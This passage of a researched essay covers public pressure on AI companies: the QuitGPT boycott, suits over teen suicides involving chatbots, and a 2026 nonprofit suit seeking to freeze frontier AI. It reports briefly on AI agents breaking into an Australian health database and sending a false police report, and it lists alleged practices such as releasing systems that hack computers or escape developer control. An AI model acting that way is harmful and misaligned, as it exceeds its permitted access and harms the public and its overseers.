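Customers also put pressure on AI companies in February 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and lost its contract on February 27. *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own deal hours later, after the Defense Department agreed to limits similar to those Anthropic had wanted. An online campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

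The campaign's size is hard to establish because its figures combine different actions and nobody has published a count of cancelled subscriptions. Euronews' *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal* (2026) reports a claim that 1.5 million people had "taken action", which included sharing a message on social media or signing up on the website. A few days later, IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) described the same 1.5 million as people who had pledged to delete the app. The number then grew to 2.5 million. SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal* calls these "engagements", while The Business Standard's headline, *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal*, describes them as boycotting users.

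Data from app-tracking companies are more reliable, although they measure something else.

| Measure | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| People who "took action", according to QuitGPT | 1.5 million, later 2.5 million | How many had cancelled or had ever paid |
| American removals of the ChatGPT phone app | Up 295% in one day | The usual daily number, and people who use the website |
| American downloads of ChatGPT, 28 February | Down 13% from the day before | Existing users |
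| American downloads of Claude, 28 February | Up 51% | Whether the new users had left ChatGPT |

The Business Standard reported the figure for removals, and The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows* reported the figure for downloads. A 295% rise means almost four times as many people as usual removed the app that day. Removing the app does not cancel a subscription, so some of those people may have kept paying OpenAI.

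ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time. If all 1.5 million people had been users and had left, OpenAI would have lost one user in 600. If each had also been paying $20 a month, it would have lost $360 million a year, less than 2% of revenue that was running at over $20 billion a year. The real loss must have been far smaller, because most users pay nothing. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users that September in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

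A news summary in Feedbagel's *"QuitGPT" Boycott Movement Gains Momentum as Users Protest OpenAI's Military Deal* reports that removals of ChatGPT were up 132% year over year in April and 413% in May, and that ChatGPT's growth was slowing. Boycotts usually fade, so the larger rise in May suggests other causes as well, such as better competing products.

OpenAI kept the contract but made a small concession on one of the campaign's complaints. Within days, Altman said the contract would rule out deliberate surveillance of Americans. According to SlashGear, he also said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not get access to OpenAI's services unless the contract changed. The company was also facing critical journalists and its own angry staff that week, and replacing a good engineer costs more than losing a subscriber.

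### When boycotts work

Research on boycotts suggests that the number of people who stop buying matters less than campaigners assume. Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies that national newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to give in when the boycott got a lot of press coverage and when their sales or reputation had already been falling. Few boycotts hurt sales much, so executives seem to have been protecting the company's reputation.

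Boycotts can also provoke the other side. When the head of the American food company Goya praised President Trump in 2020, critics called for a boycott and supporters bought more. Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found that sales rose by 22% but returned to normal within three weeks. But sales of Bud Light, an American beer, fell by about a quarter in 2023 after conservatives objected to its work with a transgender influencer, and they stayed low for months. Drinkers could pick up a nearly identical beer from the same shelf, and their friends could see which one they were holding.

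The environmental movement's best-known success came from a narrower demand. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage platform, in the Atlantic. Greenpeace activists occupied it, and many German drivers stopped buying Shell's petrol. Shell abandoned the plan within weeks, although the British government had approved it. The company could satisfy the boycotters by changing one decision about one platform, while giving up very little of its business.

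ChatGPT is as easy to replace as the beer was, and its users objected to a specific contract, as Shell's customers objected to a specific platform. But unlike the earlier boycotts, a boycott over AI risk can end up supporting another company that does what the boycotters fear. People who left ChatGPT for Claude switched from one frontier developer to another. This rewarded Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms, as many of them intended, but it does nothing for someone who worries about all frontier development. A large part of the companies' income also comes from businesses, which consumer campaigns don't reach.

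Organised groups with legal rights have got quicker results. OpenAI's video generator Sora let people make clips of Martin Luther King Jr. and Michael Jackson, and the company restricted such clips only after family estates and an actors' union protested (Fortune, 2025). An estate can often sue over the use of a dead person's likeness, so OpenAI had more to fear from a few families than from many annoyed viewers.

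### Parents' lawsuits and changes for minors

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer killed himself. She also sued the company's founders and Google. *Ensuring AI Safety*, by Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers brought the case, calls it the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company. The lawyers relied on old doctrines such as product liability, under which a manufacturer can owe damages for a dangerous design. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

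Character.AI announced new protections when the first lawsuits were filed, and in October 2025 it went much further by barring under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. A 29 October headline on Public Citizen's website called the company right, "belatedly". By then, a year after Garcia sued, the company also faced other pressures. The Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from chatbot companies in September, and the day before the announcement two senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors. Character.AI itself mentioned news reports and questions from regulators.

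The lawsuits still deserve a good part of the credit, because they produced many of those news reports and gave legislators more documented cases to act on, and because Garcia had testified to the Senate in September. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot caused the deaths.

OpenAI responded faster. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, sued the company on 26 August 2025. The same day, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and said it was sharing its plans then because of recent cases of people in crisis. A week later it promised parental controls, which it launched at the end of September. OpenAI may already have been working on the controls, so it might have introduced them anyway.

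These are changes in developers' conduct, the fifth level of result, and they happened without a final judgment in any of the cases. More cases are pending. Tech Justice Law's case list showed another family's suit against OpenAI as active in May 2026, and Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) mentions one over a teenager's fatal overdose. A company facing a bereaved family before a jury has strong reasons to settle and to fix the fault. But the remedies address the particular injury, so these suits have made chatbots safer for teenagers without affecting how companies train their most powerful models.

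EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 and asked a court to declare its sale and marketing of ChatGPT in the state a public nuisance. In September, the state also requested an order to stop OpenAI from building new models without outside supervision. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026) reports that this request was still pending in November, and that eight other states had sued OpenAI in October. Those states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values.

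After Florida's request, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had already reported in July that, according to Altman, the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause training. Unless there were two pauses, the break-in led to the pause before Florida made its request.

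### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits went further than any state. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, 2026). Hetzscholdt (2026) explains in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* that the plaintiffs want an order barring the companies from developing or releasing any system more capable than their best on the day of the suit, and from letting AI conduct or direct research into more capable AI.

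The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices and lets a judge order a company to stop them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- developing superintelligence, or AI that matches humans at most mental tasks;
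- releasing advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- releasing systems that hack other people's computers;
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control.

They also argue that these practices are a public nuisance, a harm to the health or property of the community as a whole.

Much of their evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 remark that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes very badly. It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors, in its share sale documents, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The defendants will find it awkward to call the danger imaginary. But quoting executives this way may discourage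 them from voicing their worries.

The plaintiffs must first show that they are entitled to sue, a requirement called standing that has ended earlier cases. Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii lawyer who explained his reasons in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company had proper safety measures. The US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) because the harms Hunt described were speculative, they did not affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii, and an order against OpenAI would leave its competitors free to operate. The judge let him amend most of his claims. She also cited a 2024 California ruling in which another judge told plaintiffs worried about AI's danger to humanity that "they are in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

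The non-profits have avoided some of Hunt's problems. They sued five companies instead of one, and they can point to events since his case, including AI agents that got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to Philadelphia's police. They also sued in state court, where the federal rules on standing do not apply, though California's law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. Swenson reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy, so the argument has a real chance.

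Winning the order they want would be much harder. Nothing in California law prohibits building a more capable model, so the plaintiffs have to show that doing so is unfair or a nuisance. Hacking is already a crime, which makes the claim about systems that break into other people's computers the strongest of the five. But a judge who accepted only that claim could order better containment instead of a freeze. Hetzscholdt, who finds the evidence of control problems credible, similarly notes that companies may sell aircraft and medicines without being able to predict every effect, as long as they manage the risks.

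Judges are also reluctant to make policy for an entire industry. In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers doubted that anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster. Plaintiffs who ask for a freeze before trial will face the test that Musk failed in 2025, when he tried to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. According to *What the headlines miss about the latest decision*, both the facts and the law must clearly favour the person asking. Musk's claims against OpenAI later failed too.

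Climate lawsuits offer the plaintiffs mixed precedents. The Dutch foundation Urgenda and about 900 citizens sued their government in 2013, and in 2019 the Dutch supreme court confirmed that the government had to cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. In the United States, 21 young people sued the federal government in 2015 over its support for fossil fuels. An appeals court accepted that climate change was harming them but ruled in 2020 that any remedy had to come from politicians, and the case ended in 2025 without a trial. The Dutch judges could enforce a duty their government already had under human rights law, whereas American judges have no comparable rule on how capable an AI model may be.

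Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from the companies as of 13 November. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive the papers, so a lack of response in early December means little. The case has reached only the first level of result. The non-profits might obtain internal documents about safety even if they lose, but only if the judge lets the case proceed far enough.

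### Who can use each route

The routes differ greatly in what they demand of a person.

| Route | Who can use it | What it takes | Furthest result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Anyone | A few minutes | Attention, and language that politicians reused |
| Boycott | Any customer | Giving up a service or switching | Tighter contract terms, with staff and press pressure at the same time |
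| Speaking out or leaving | Employees | Possibly a job | OpenAI stopped silencing former staff |
| Suit over an injury | The injured person or family | Proof of harm, a lawyer, often years | New protections for minors |
| Suit to stop development | States, and groups that can show a loss | Lawyers and years | No ruling yet |

The easy routes have mostly produced small results, but comparing them with lawsuits is a little unfair. Families sue because something terrible has happened, so nobody can choose that route in advance. Lawsuits can also take a very long time. Counties in California began a public nuisance case against lead paint makers in 2000 and settled it for $305 million in 2019. If AI develops as quickly as its builders expect, a case that took 19 years would end too late to prevent the harm.

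People who have no injury to sue over can still support lawsuits. They can donate to the non-profits that bring these cases, or report a harmful experience with a chatbot to their state's attorney general, who can sue on the public's behalf. A detailed complaint with dates and saved conversations is more useful to a prosecutor than another signature on an open letter. People who cancel a subscription can tell the company which decision made them leave and what would bring them back, so the company can respond.
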